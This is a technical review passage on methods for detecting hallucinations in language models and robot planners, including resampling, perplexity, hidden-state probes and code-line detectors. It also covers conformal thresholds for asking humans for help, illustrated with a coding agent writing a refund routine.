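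The score applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't show which answer is right. It would still be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were the correct ones. Chakrabarti adapts the method to score a single claim by sorting 25 samples according to whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and taking the entropy of those three groups. A claim that all 25 samples contradict therefore gets an entropy of zero, the same as a claim that they all entail.

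The grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The detector put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Across 30 pairings of a task with a 2023 model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a target, including consistent mistakes that the method isn't meant to find, so its AUROC on confabulations alone should be higher.

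Longer text needs an extra step, since two biographies can differ in every sentence without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4 and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They compared each claim with three new answers to each of its questions. The discrete version of semantic entropy beat asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

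### Disagreement about what a robot should do

Chakraborty and colleagues' survey includes nine detectors that analyse a model's samples without access to its internals, and only CLARA appears under planning. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) designed it for robots that take spoken or typed commands, which can be clear, ambiguous or infeasible. The category depends on the robot. For example, "He looks tired, can you help him?" is clear enough for a cooking robot next to a coffee machine but infeasible for a cleaning robot.

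CLARA varies the prompt as well as the random draw. For each of 15 samples, it picks a random set of worked examples and shuffles the list of objects in the scene, because language models tend to give too much weight to whatever comes last in the prompt. It also asks the model to consider how ambiguous the goal is. The model should produce the same action for a clear command however the prompt is arranged, but its action for an unclear command depends on the arrangement.

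The detector then compares the proposed actions. It takes the words that vary, such as the name of the object to pick up, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the average distance between pairs. When told to "pick a block" from red, yellow and blue blocks, the model picked a different colour in each of three samples. The distances between the colours were 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, for an average of just over 2.

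Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for commands known to be clear, so about one clear command in five will look uncertain. If a command's score is above the threshold, CLARA gives the model a description of what the robot can do and prompts it to judge whether the robot could carry out the command. CLARA labels the command infeasible if the model answers "no" and ambiguous if it answers "yes". For an ambiguous command, the model then writes a question for the user, such as which block they want.

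On a set of 5,222 commands with scene descriptions, CLARA separated clear commands from the rest with an AUROC of 0.870 using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Entropy from token probabilities did almost as well, at 0.867, so CLARA's main advantage is that it works without those probabilities. CLARA put 71% of commands in the correct category out of three, compared with 53% when the researchers asked the model to choose. Shuffling mattered more in a simulation of a robot moving blocks, where removing it cut the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.762. In 18 trials with a real robot, CLARA classified 16 commands correctly.

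Its failures come from both stages. "Cook something delicious for me" scored 1.22, just below the threshold of 1.24, so the robot treated it as clear and reached for the bacon. In another case, a cooking robot was told to clean the kitchen after cooking a meal, and the model called the job feasible, apparently because the command mentioned cooking. Resampling doesn't help with this second kind of error because the feasibility check is a single answer from the same model.

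CLARA attributes disagreement between samples to the command, whereas SelfCheckGPT attributes it to the model's knowledge. The samples alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Plans and programs can also differ because several of them are good. Ten correct refund routines may share almost no code, so some detectors run the sampled programs and compare what they do instead.

### Better labels and simpler rivals

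Many published scores for these detectors depend on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The answer "Portugal" scores 1, but "Fado is the national music of Portugal" shares only one of its seven words with the reference and scores 0.25, so the rule labels this correct answer a hallucination.

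*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers with the reference answers provided. On 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods conflicted, agreement with human annotators was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE. The researchers then tested detectors on answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to questions from three standard sets. The table gives the average AUROC under each kind of label. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions, and Eigenscore compares the hidden states of several sampled answers.

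| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

With the improved labels, semantic entropy was the best detector for both models, although its score fell somewhat on Mistral. Eigenscore had looked better only because the earlier labels came from ROUGE. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports another detector based on hidden states that beats semantic entropy by about 0.004 on average, but the paper's labels also come from ROUGE, so such a small gap is weak evidence that the detector is better.

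*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that the mean and spread of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy. This is less surprising when the labels come from ROUGE, since the fado example shows that a few extra words can cause a correct answer to be labelled a hallucination. Still, anyone proposing a new detector should show that it beats answer length. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) includes answer length among its baselines for this or a similar reason, and cites two surveys that found limited progress in detection accuracy despite the many new methods.

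The judge's labels also have a problem, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. If a model answers "I don't know" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, so the refusal counts as a hallucination the detector missed, even though most people wouldn't call it one.

Results from 2026 look much worse for resampling. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for the best imitation of SelfCheckGPT. The paper's proposed detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.825 in its best run. These results show that semantic entropy can do badly on some data, but the size of the gap needs independent confirmation because all three figures come from the developers' own benchmark.

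Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested hallucination detectors on three small open models. No sampling detector had an AUROC above 0.541, while classifiers that used hidden states scored at least 0.904. The test set-up explains most of this difference. The benchmark supplied the answers to be judged, typically a true one and a false one for the same question. The sampling detectors measured only how much the model's own answers to that question varied, without using the supplied answers. A detector that gives both answers in every pair the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however well it identifies questions the model can't answer. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch rather than to a weakness in the sampling methods.

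None of these comparisons shows which detector is best for a given amount of computing. Aiersilan describes the comparison as matched in compute, but the hidden-state classifiers needed one pass through the model, while the sampling detectors needed five or ten generated answers per prompt. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that when Llama's prompt included five worked examples, perplexity scored 0.784 from a single answer and semantic entropy scored 0.773 from ten. On Mistral, semantic entropy still scored much higher, at 0.732 against perplexity's 0.645. Whether the extra samples are worth generating seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

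### Errors that every sample repeats

The main weakness of resampling is that a model can make the same mistake every time, and better labels don't help with this. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the training data contained a common misconception. Drawing more samples only estimates the model's own distribution more precisely, so if the model gives the same false answer nearly every time, nearly all of the samples will agree on it.

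A model asked about a library it has never seen may give a different answer each time. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Hallucination Detection*. They put 64 questions to Llama 2 and Llama 3 about events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended but before Llama 3's did. Llama 2's answers were more spread out, and a detector based on the distances between answers was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

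This is weak support because the two models differ in more than their cut-off dates, and because the researchers pooled the distances between all the answers each model gave. With 16 answers to each of 64 questions, there are 523,776 pairs, and only 7,680 of them (about 1.5%) compare two answers to the same question. We can therefore learn little from the result about whether a model's guesses vary widely when someone repeats one question.

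There are good reasons to expect both patterns for library names. In the invented example, the model gave add_entry a probability of about 0.5. Ten samples might then contain five calls to add_entry, three to post_entry and two to a third function. If the detector treats each name as a separate meaning, the entropy is 1.03 nats, which is a clear warning.

But function names follow conventions. Public code has many functions called add_something, which makes the model likely to produce add_entry, and even more likely if the prompt includes a few of the company's other functions with names like add_account. Suppose the probability of add_entry rises to 0.97. Ten independent samples will then all contain this wrong name about 74% of the time, and in those cases the entropy will be zero. This argument is based on how sampling works, and none of the experiments above measured the effect on private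 code.

Grouping by meaning can make matters worse here. In ordinary English, adding an entry and posting an entry mean much the same, so an NLI model might put add_entry and post_entry in one group and hide the disagreement that matters. The crude, word-counting version of SelfCheckGPT would keep them apart.

The other two errors in the refund routine may well be consistent across samples too. If most of the public code the model learned from passes amounts in dollars, all ten samples may pass dollars to post_entry. Since many payment systems make repeated calls safe, the model may write in all ten notes that this library does. Varying the prompt as CLARA does could expose a name that the model copied from whichever example came last, but it can't supply a fact about the library that the model never had.

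## Reading token probabilities and internal states

Resampling needs several answers to the same prompt, but token probabilities and the model's hidden states provide evidence from a single answer.

### Perplexity and confident mistakes

Perplexity combines the token probabilities into one score for a whole output. For N tokens, t₁ to t_N, that follow a prompt x, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × [ln p(t₁ | x) + … + ln p(t_N | x, t₁, …, t_N₋₁)])

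Dividing by N stops long outputs from scoring badly just because they are long. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 4 means its uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Low token probability is somewhat associated with error. In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) tested whether next-token probabilities (NTPs) could help detect hallucinations in vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and write text. They had LLaVA, an open VLM, describe 350 images. Annotators took four statements from each description and labelled each as true or hallucinated. Small classifiers using simple statistics of the token probabilities, such as the mean and standard deviation, did almost as well as asking LLaVA whether each statement was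 correct, with far less computation. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

The same experiment shows a weakness of token probabilities. When the researchers fed each description back into the model without the image, the new probabilities had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the old ones. Much of a token's probability therefore reflects what usually comes next in such a description, regardless of what is in the image.

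Results on factual questions are mixed, as *The Illusion of Progress* showed for perplexity. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three older models, entropy from token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.66, while semantic entropy averaged 0.75 to 0.77. For one model, token-probability entropy scored 0.47 on biomedical questions, slightly worse than chance.

Perplexity shares resampling's main weakness, since a model that has learned something false gives the false answer a high probability. Perplexity can also flag correct answers, because a model may be unsure only about which of several good words to use.

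In the accounting library example, the model gave "add" a probability of 0.55 and "_entry" 0.9, so the wrong name, add_entry, has a perplexity of 1/√(0.55 × 0.9), or 1.42. The right name begins with "post", which had a probability of 0.30. If "_entry" was just as likely after "post", post_entry has a perplexity of 1.92, and a detector that used perplexity would rate the correct name as more suspicious than the invented one.

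### Adding feasibility and payoff

Robot planners can correct a model's probabilities with information from elsewhere. SayCan did this in the sponge example with each skill's chance of success. SayCanPay adds a third factor, the expected payoff, which estimates how much the action would help to reach the goal. Suppose a robot has to clean up a spill and is choosing between two actions, with these invented numbers:

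| Action | Model's probability | Chance of success | Payoff | Product without payoff | Product with payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| Go to the sink | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.216 |

Both actions are feasible, so feasibility alone leaves the drawer ahead. Adding the payoff sends the robot to the sink.

The extra factors can outweigh a confident mistake because they don't come from the language model's word probabilities. A coding agent could use the same idea by looking up each function in the library. The lookup would give add_entry a feasibility of 0 and post_entry a feasibility of 1, so the agent would choose post_entry despite its lower probability. To catch the mix-up of dollars and cents, the agent would need a payoff estimate that accounted for the size of the refund.

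### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether an output is correct. To build one, researchers run the model on a set of outputs and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They label each output as correct or hallucinated, then train the classifier on the recorded states and labels without changing the language model.

The simplest version is a linear probe. If h is the hidden state, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, the probe computes

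p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights of the same length as h, w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that best separate the two labels.

The last step is to test the probe on outputs that weren't in the training data, preferably on new topics. A probe that has seen only statements about capital cities might learn which cities are famous and fail on statements about chemistry.

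SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, was an early detector of this kind. It classifies statements as true or false from the hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. Aiersilan repeated the procedure in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. All three were quantized (their weights were stored at a lower precision of 4 bits each to save memory), so the experiment could run on one consumer graphics card. The table gives the range of AUROC for linear probes across the three models.

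| Test set | What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers and plausible human misconceptions | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia supports and claims it refutes | 0.921–0.960 |
| HaluEval-QA | Correct and hallucinated answers, with a relevant passage in the prompt | 0.997–0.998 |
| Synthetic facts | Simple true and false statements, such as capitals and chemical symbols | 0.998–1.000 |

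A larger classifier with two hidden layers never beat the linear probe by more than 0.01, so a straight dividing line seems to capture nearly all of the difference. On the three non-synthetic sets, the probes worked best in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral and in somewhat later layers of Qwen.

These scores probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice. The main reason is that the benchmarks supplied the answers, so the probes were never tested on text the models had written themselves. The tests were also small, each using a fifth of a dataset of at most 400 items. Aiersilan appears to have chosen the best layer by its test score, but this is probably a minor problem, since by Aiersilan's estimate a fixed layer would lower the score by at most 0.02.

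The near-perfect result on HaluEval-QA may also reflect surface differences between the answers, such as length. On that set, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 without any training. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant evidence when the answer is correct. But the first layer has done very little processing, so the measure may instead be picking up those surface differences.

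Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes found a general sign of truth or a separate pattern in each dataset.

### Finding the wrong line of code

An engineer who learns that a 200-line program is probably wrong still has to find the error. *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation* (Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores each line separately. The paper defines hallucination broadly, as any code that looks plausible but is incorrect, so the call that passes dollars would count.

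Their data came from an existing collection of model-written programs paired with correct versions. The tasks were either to write Python functions or to repair faulty Java code. The researchers labeled lines by comparing each program with its correct version using diff, a tool that lists the lines to remove and add to turn one file into another. Any line that diff would remove counted as hallucinated. Where diff would only add a line, they labeled the line just after the missing one instead.

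Suppose the correct refund routine contains `post_entry(account, dollars * 100)` and the agent wrote `post_entry(account, dollars)`. A diff would mark the agent's line as removed and the correct one as added, so the agent's line would be labelled a hallucination.

This method can mislabel correct code because diff compares text rather than behaviour. In one case, a model called a running total `sum` and the correct version called it `num`, so diff marked several valid lines as hallucinated. Compared with manual labels, the diff labels had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.75.

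The detector is a small Transformer, the same type of network as the language model. For each token, it takes the hidden states from several layers, the attention weights (which show how strongly the model drew on recent tokens) and the token probabilities. It processes these together with the rest of the program, averages the result over the tokens in each line, and gives that line a score between 0 and 1. Training takes less than an hour, and running the detector adds 10–30% to code generation time.

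The researchers compared it with a wide range of baselines on three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder and on CodeLlama 7B, all released in 2023 or early 2024. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score roughly the share of lines that are hallucinated.

| Detector | DeepSeek 1.3B | DeepSeek 6.7B | DeepSeek 33B | CodeLlama 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
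| Random scores | 0.313 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.256 |
| Perplexity | 0.240 | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.205 |
| Probability of the whole line | 0.277 | 0.250 | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.235 |
| Highest token entropy in the line | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.168 | 0.270 | 0.242 |
| Asking a model, with one example | 0.462 | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.269 | 0.312 |
| Attention of each token to itself | 0.493 | 0.336 | 0.303 | 0.454 | 0.397 |
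| CodeBERT, which uses only the code's text | 0.539 | 0.359 | 0.339 | 0.471 | 0.427 |
| Linear probe on attention to the prompt | 0.520 | 0.385 | 0.552 | 0.621 | 0.520 |
| Linear probe on hidden states and other features | 0.677 | 0.550 | 0.471 | 0.742 | 0.610 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.669 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.735 | 0.638 |
| Transformer on all its features | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.575 | 0.811 | 0.678 |

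(The paper prints 0.472 as CodeBERT's average, but its four scores average 0.427.)

Perplexity did no better than random scores. Token probabilities worked poorly even with a more sophisticated classifier, the Transformer, which scored only 0.255 when they were its only input. It scored 0.654 with hidden states alone, so nearly all of its success comes from the hidden states.

It is less clear that the Transformer is necessary, because its average lead over the small neural network is 0.04, with standard errors of around 0.07. The smaller network did slightly better on the largest DeepSeek model, and the two performed about equally on Llama 3 8B.

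The scores fall as DeepSeek-Coder gets bigger, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude from this that larger models make subtler errors. Part of the fall is due to the share of hallucinated lines in the test data, which was 30% for the smallest model and 20% for the middle one. This kind of score tends to fall when there are fewer hallucinations to find.

The detectors' ranking doesn't seem to be a result of the noisy labels. The researchers had GPT-5.2 relabel the data for the 6.7B model, which brought the labels much closer to the manual ones, and then retrained the main detectors. The Transformer's score fell from 0.606 to 0.499 and the small network's from 0.570 to 0.477, but the detectors stayed in the same order.

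The detector was much less useful for judging whole functions. The researchers flagged a function if any line scored above 0.5, which misjudged 82 of 205 functions. Approving every function would have misjudged 86. They hadn't tuned the threshold, so a better one may exist, but a detector that scores well at ranking lines can still make poor decisions about which code to accept.

### Probes on newer models

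*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), a master's thesis, tested probes on four open models from the second half of 2025: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3.1 32B. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench algorithm problems and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks that require popular Python libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests. All ten programs for a problem went into the same split of the data, so no probe was tested on a problem from its training set.

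The probes used the last layer's hidden state at a single token, usually near the end of the response. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the algorithm problems, depending on the model, but only 0.64 to 0.73 on the library tasks. Adding more tokens or processing the whole sequence of hidden states did not consistently improve the results.

A probe on the hidden state at the first token of the response already reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on the algorithm problems. The model hasn't written any of the program at that point, so the probe can't be detecting a mistake in it. Presumably it detects how hard the problem is. That helps in deciding which answers to review, but is much less useful for choosing between two programs written for the same problem.

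The thesis's best F1 score, 0.96, comes from Nemotron on the algorithm problems. About 87% of the programs in that data were correct, and the task was to identify the correct ones, so calling every program correct would already give an F1 of about 0.93.

There is better evidence that hidden states contain more information than the output probabilities. Klassert compared a probe with methods that recalibrate the model's own probabilities, using another group's set of Qwen3-Coder answers. The probe's squared error was 59% lower than that of always predicting the average success rate, and the best recalibration method's was 47% lower. However, some answers contained no program, and a probe can probably recognise those easily.

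Klassert also used probes to look for faulty lines. Another model repaired the failing programs with as few edits as possible, and the differences between the two versions supplied the labels. On a mix of sound and faulty programs, the probes ranked lines fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, but F1 never rose above 0.32, even with a tuned threshold, because faulty lines were too rare.

The probes were more helpful on programs that had already failed their tests. For Qwen3-Coder, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time, compared with 59% for random picks. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 71% and 38%. Klassert therefore recommends using one probe to find suspicious programs and another to show engineers which lines are likely to be faulty.

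### Transfer to other code and other models

A company that installs a ready-made probe will use it on code that differs from the probe's training data. Both studies measured how much performance drops as a result. The scores from Andriushchenko and colleagues are areas under the precision–recall curve for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and Klassert's are AUROCs across the four models.

| Training data | Test data | Score after transfer | Score when trained on the test task |
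|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Repairing Java | 0.309 (random: 0.255) | 0.614 |
| Repairing Java (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Writing Python | 0.288 (random: 0.176) | 0.349 |
| Algorithm problems (Klassert) | Library tasks | 0.58–0.65 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Library tasks (Klassert) | Algorithm problems | 0.73–0.82 | 0.85–0.90 |

The detector trained on Python writing tasks was close to useless on Java repair tasks. Both the language and the task changed, so we can't tell which change hurt performance more. A detector trained on both kinds of data recovered most of the loss, scoring 0.561 on the Java repairs. Klassert also describes another group's detector, PtTrust, which was trained only on Python and still found errors in Java code. Changing the language may therefore matter less than changing the task.

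Klassert's closest test to an unfamiliar library was to train the probe without one domain of library tasks, such as cryptography or networking, and then test it on that domain. On average across the domains, each model's probe scores fell by about 0.02 or less. The scores had little room to fall, though, because they were only moderate on library tasks to begin with. The domains were also new only to the probe, since they involved popular public libraries that the language models had probably seen many times in training.

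None of these studies tested a probe on private code, where the library is new to both the language model and the probe. It's uncertain whether the hidden states would still separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. They might differ when a model is guessing a name, in which case a probe could flag add_entry. The claim about safe retries looks harder to catch because it is true of many payment systems, so a probe that learned from public facts may well accept it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that their detector missed errors when the prompt lacked necessary information, as it often would with an undocumented internal library.

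The accounting company could train its own probe if its agent used an open model. The 6.7B detector needed only 653 training samples, and the company could label its own samples by comparing the agent's code with the version its engineers finally accepted. Style changes would cause the same kind of noise as `sum` and `num`. Inserting artificial errors would be quicker, but Klassert cites research on ordinary text in which probes trained on artificial hallucinations were less accurate on natural ones.

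The company might then have to start again whenever it changed models. The hidden states of Klassert's four models have different lengths, from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, so a probe built for one can't process the states of another. An updated version of the same model might keep the length, but training can change what the numbers represent. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that a detector trained for one model may not work on another, and neither study tested a probe on an updated version. Some features may transfer between models better than hidden states do. According to Klassert, Lookback Lens, a detector that compares a model's attention to the prompt with its attention to its own text, worked across different model sizes without retraining.

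### When the provider withholds the internals

Companies can't attach a probe to most closed models, because the providers usually withhold the hidden states and sometimes the token probabilities too.

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest studying a surrogate, an open model trained to imitate the closed one. A company could also feed the closed model's generated code to an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. This idea follows from Aiersilan's set-up, in which the probes judged answers that the models hadn't written. Neither paper tests it on code from a closed model. The probe also couldn't measure the closed model's uncertainty, and an open model that has never seen the accounting library has no better basis for telling post_entry from add_entry.

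## Calibrated thresholds for asking a human

An agent can't act on any of these scores until somebody chooses a threshold. The accounting company could tell its agent to ask an engineer whenever its best option has a probability below 0.6, but the company wouldn't know how often the agent would still make mistakes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that the error rate stays within a limit chosen in advance.

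### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the agent has to decide which function should record a refund, and the model gives each option a probability. The company collects N earlier questions of the same kind, and an engineer marks the correct option in each. These examples are the calibration set. Each one gets a nonconformity score:

sᵢ = 1 − (the probability the model gave the correct option)

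A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. If ε is the error rate the company will accept, it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score, q, is the k/N quantile of the calibration scores. For a new question, the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, and the options it keeps form the prediction set. If exactly one remains, the agent goes ahead with it. Otherwise it asks for help.

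With 19 examples and an error target of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 19 scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.72 and 0.91. The 18th smallest is 0.72, so the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the model gives add_entry a probability of 0.55, post_entry 0.30 and two other options the remaining 0.15, the agent keeps only the first two and asks an engineer which one to use.

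The method guarantees that

P(the correct option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

The reason is quite simple. If the new question comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are put in order. The correct option passes if its score lands in one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. (Ties can only raise this.)

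This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Poor probabilities raise the calibration scores, so more options pass and the agent asks more often. However, the calibration set can be too small. With eight examples and a 10% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the agent would have to keep every option.

### KnowNo

KnowNo (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, *Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023) applies this method to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and uses the probabilities of the five answer letters as the scores.

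Using letters avoids the problem that a sentence's probability depends on its length. Ren and colleagues also tried scoring whole sentences, with and without perplexity's correction for length. For instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time when it scored sentences and 79% of the time when it used letters.

Plans with several steps need another change, because what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so the steps aren't independent examples. Ren and colleagues treat each whole plan as one example and score it by the lowest probability assigned to any correct step. The guarantee then applies to the whole plan. If each of five steps had only its own 90% guarantee and the errors were independent, the whole plan would be right 59% of the time.

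The researchers used 400 calibration examples for each experiment. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. The main model was PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. The physical robots did three kinds of task: sorting toy food according to preferences a person had only partly stated, handling objects in an office kitchen, and choosing which of two arms to use.

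| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Cases with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Two arms | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 | 92% |

Without help, the robot chose correct plans 41% of the time when sorting food and 62% of the time in the kitchen. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, matched KnowNo's planning success but asked for help in every sorting trial and 81% of kitchen trials. KnowNo still asked for help often, partly because many instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In the two-arm experiment every instruction was ambiguous, so the robot should have asked nearly every time.

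The kitchen results also show that the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. KnowNo met its target for choosing plans, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because its arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can execute the actions it chooses and that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly. A nonexistent pedestrian in that text would violate the second assumption before conformal prediction was applied.

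When GPT-3.5 replaced PaLM 2 in KnowNo, it tended to favour the letters D and E regardless of the content. The system still chose correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

### Asking less often

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try to improve the scores before conformal prediction uses them. They first give a language model tasks with the acceptable options marked and have it explain in writing why those options are acceptable. For a new task, the system adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model reasons about its options in the same way before choosing.

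They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, many with a safety problem, such as deciding which bowl can go in a microwave. The table compares KnowNo and introspective planning, both aiming for 85% success, and a version without conformal prediction, in which the model lists the acceptable options directly.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning without it |
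|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action among the options kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Requests for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Requests for help when the task was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when acting without help | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The examples help, but the version with no guarantee does better than the one with a guarantee. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and assurance, but it may be less of a trade-off than it seems, because testing on fresh tasks also provides statistical assurance. If nobody tuned the system on those 200 tasks, 193 successes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 98% for the success rate, again assuming that future tasks resemble the tested ones. The advantage of conformal prediction is that an engineer can choose the success rate beforehand.

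In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) present HERACLEs, which reduces requests for human help by having the robot first look for another way to advance the mission. The user writes the mission as a logical formula whose parts are short instructions in ordinary language. A symbolic planner, a program that follows exact rules, picks the next instruction, and the language model chooses actions to carry it out. If more than one action passes the threshold, the robot asks the planner for a different instruction that would also advance the mission, and it asks a person only if there isn't one.

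In one example, the robot must deliver a pen, but only after delivering either a drink or an apple. The model is uncertain where to go for the drink, so the planner switches to the apple instead of asking a human for help.

With Llama 2 13B and a target of 90%, HERACLEs had a help rate of 9%, compared with 81% for KnowNo. With the newer Llama 3 8B, the rates were 20% and 67%. Much of this gap probably comes from splitting missions into small parts. With help switched off, HERACLEs planned 93% of the hardest missions correctly using GPT-3.5, compared with 14% for SayCan, which received each mission whole. HERACLEs also requires more work from the user, who has to write the formula.

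### When the options don't include a right answer

In its main experiments, HERACLEs chooses from a fixed list of 17 actions, so the right one is always available. A coding agent has no such list. It can sample several programs and use them as the options, but they may all be wrong.

Researchers have begun to address generated text and code directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) applies conformal prediction to code, and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses cases where none of the model's sampled answers is correct. Its method guarantees coverage only when the user requests an error rate above a minimum risk level. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because if the samples contain no correct answer for 25% of questions, no threshold can produce a set with a correct answer more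 than 75% of the time.

For the refund routine, ten samples might all call add_entry. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", lets a person supply the missing answer, but only if the model gives that option enough probability to pass the threshold. A model that gives add_entry a probability of 0.97 has at most 0.03 left for the fifth option.

Conformal prediction also needs a score for every option, but some providers withhold the token probabilities that would supply it. A company could instead count how often the model picks each letter. Ren and colleagues did this in one of their comparison methods, using 20 different prompts per question, and found that in some scenarios the model never picked the correct option.

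### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over all questions. If one question in ten concerns refunds, the agent could get every refund question wrong and still meet a 90% target.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases where the agent acts alone. In the household tests, KnowNo's overall success rate came within half a percentage point of its 85% target, but more than a third of the choices it made without help were wrong. People resolved many of the uncertain cases, which raised the overall rate but didn't make the unassisted choices safer. The accounting company should therefore measure the error rate among refunds that no engineer saw, because errors in those refunds will pay people the wrong amount.

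KnowNo's success guarantee also assumes that people always choose the right option when it is in the set, and stop the robot when it isn't. If the right option is in the set 90% of the time, the agent always asks, and engineers choose that option 95% of the time when it is there, the success rate is 85.5%. A new employee who sees add_entry and post_entry side by side may well choose correctly less than 95% of the time. On a set of safety-critical household tasks, 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets included a potentially unsafe option, so a careless answer could have done harm.

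### From public code to a private repository

The argument about 20 equally likely places fails if the new question comes from a different source. Suppose the company calibrates on public repositories, where the model gives the correct option at least 0.4 in 90% of cases, and sets its threshold at 0.4. In the private repository, the correct option might reach 0.4 only 60% of the time. Coverage would then fall to 60%, and the company might not notice. When add_entry gets 0.97, it is the only option that passes, and the agent doesn't ask.

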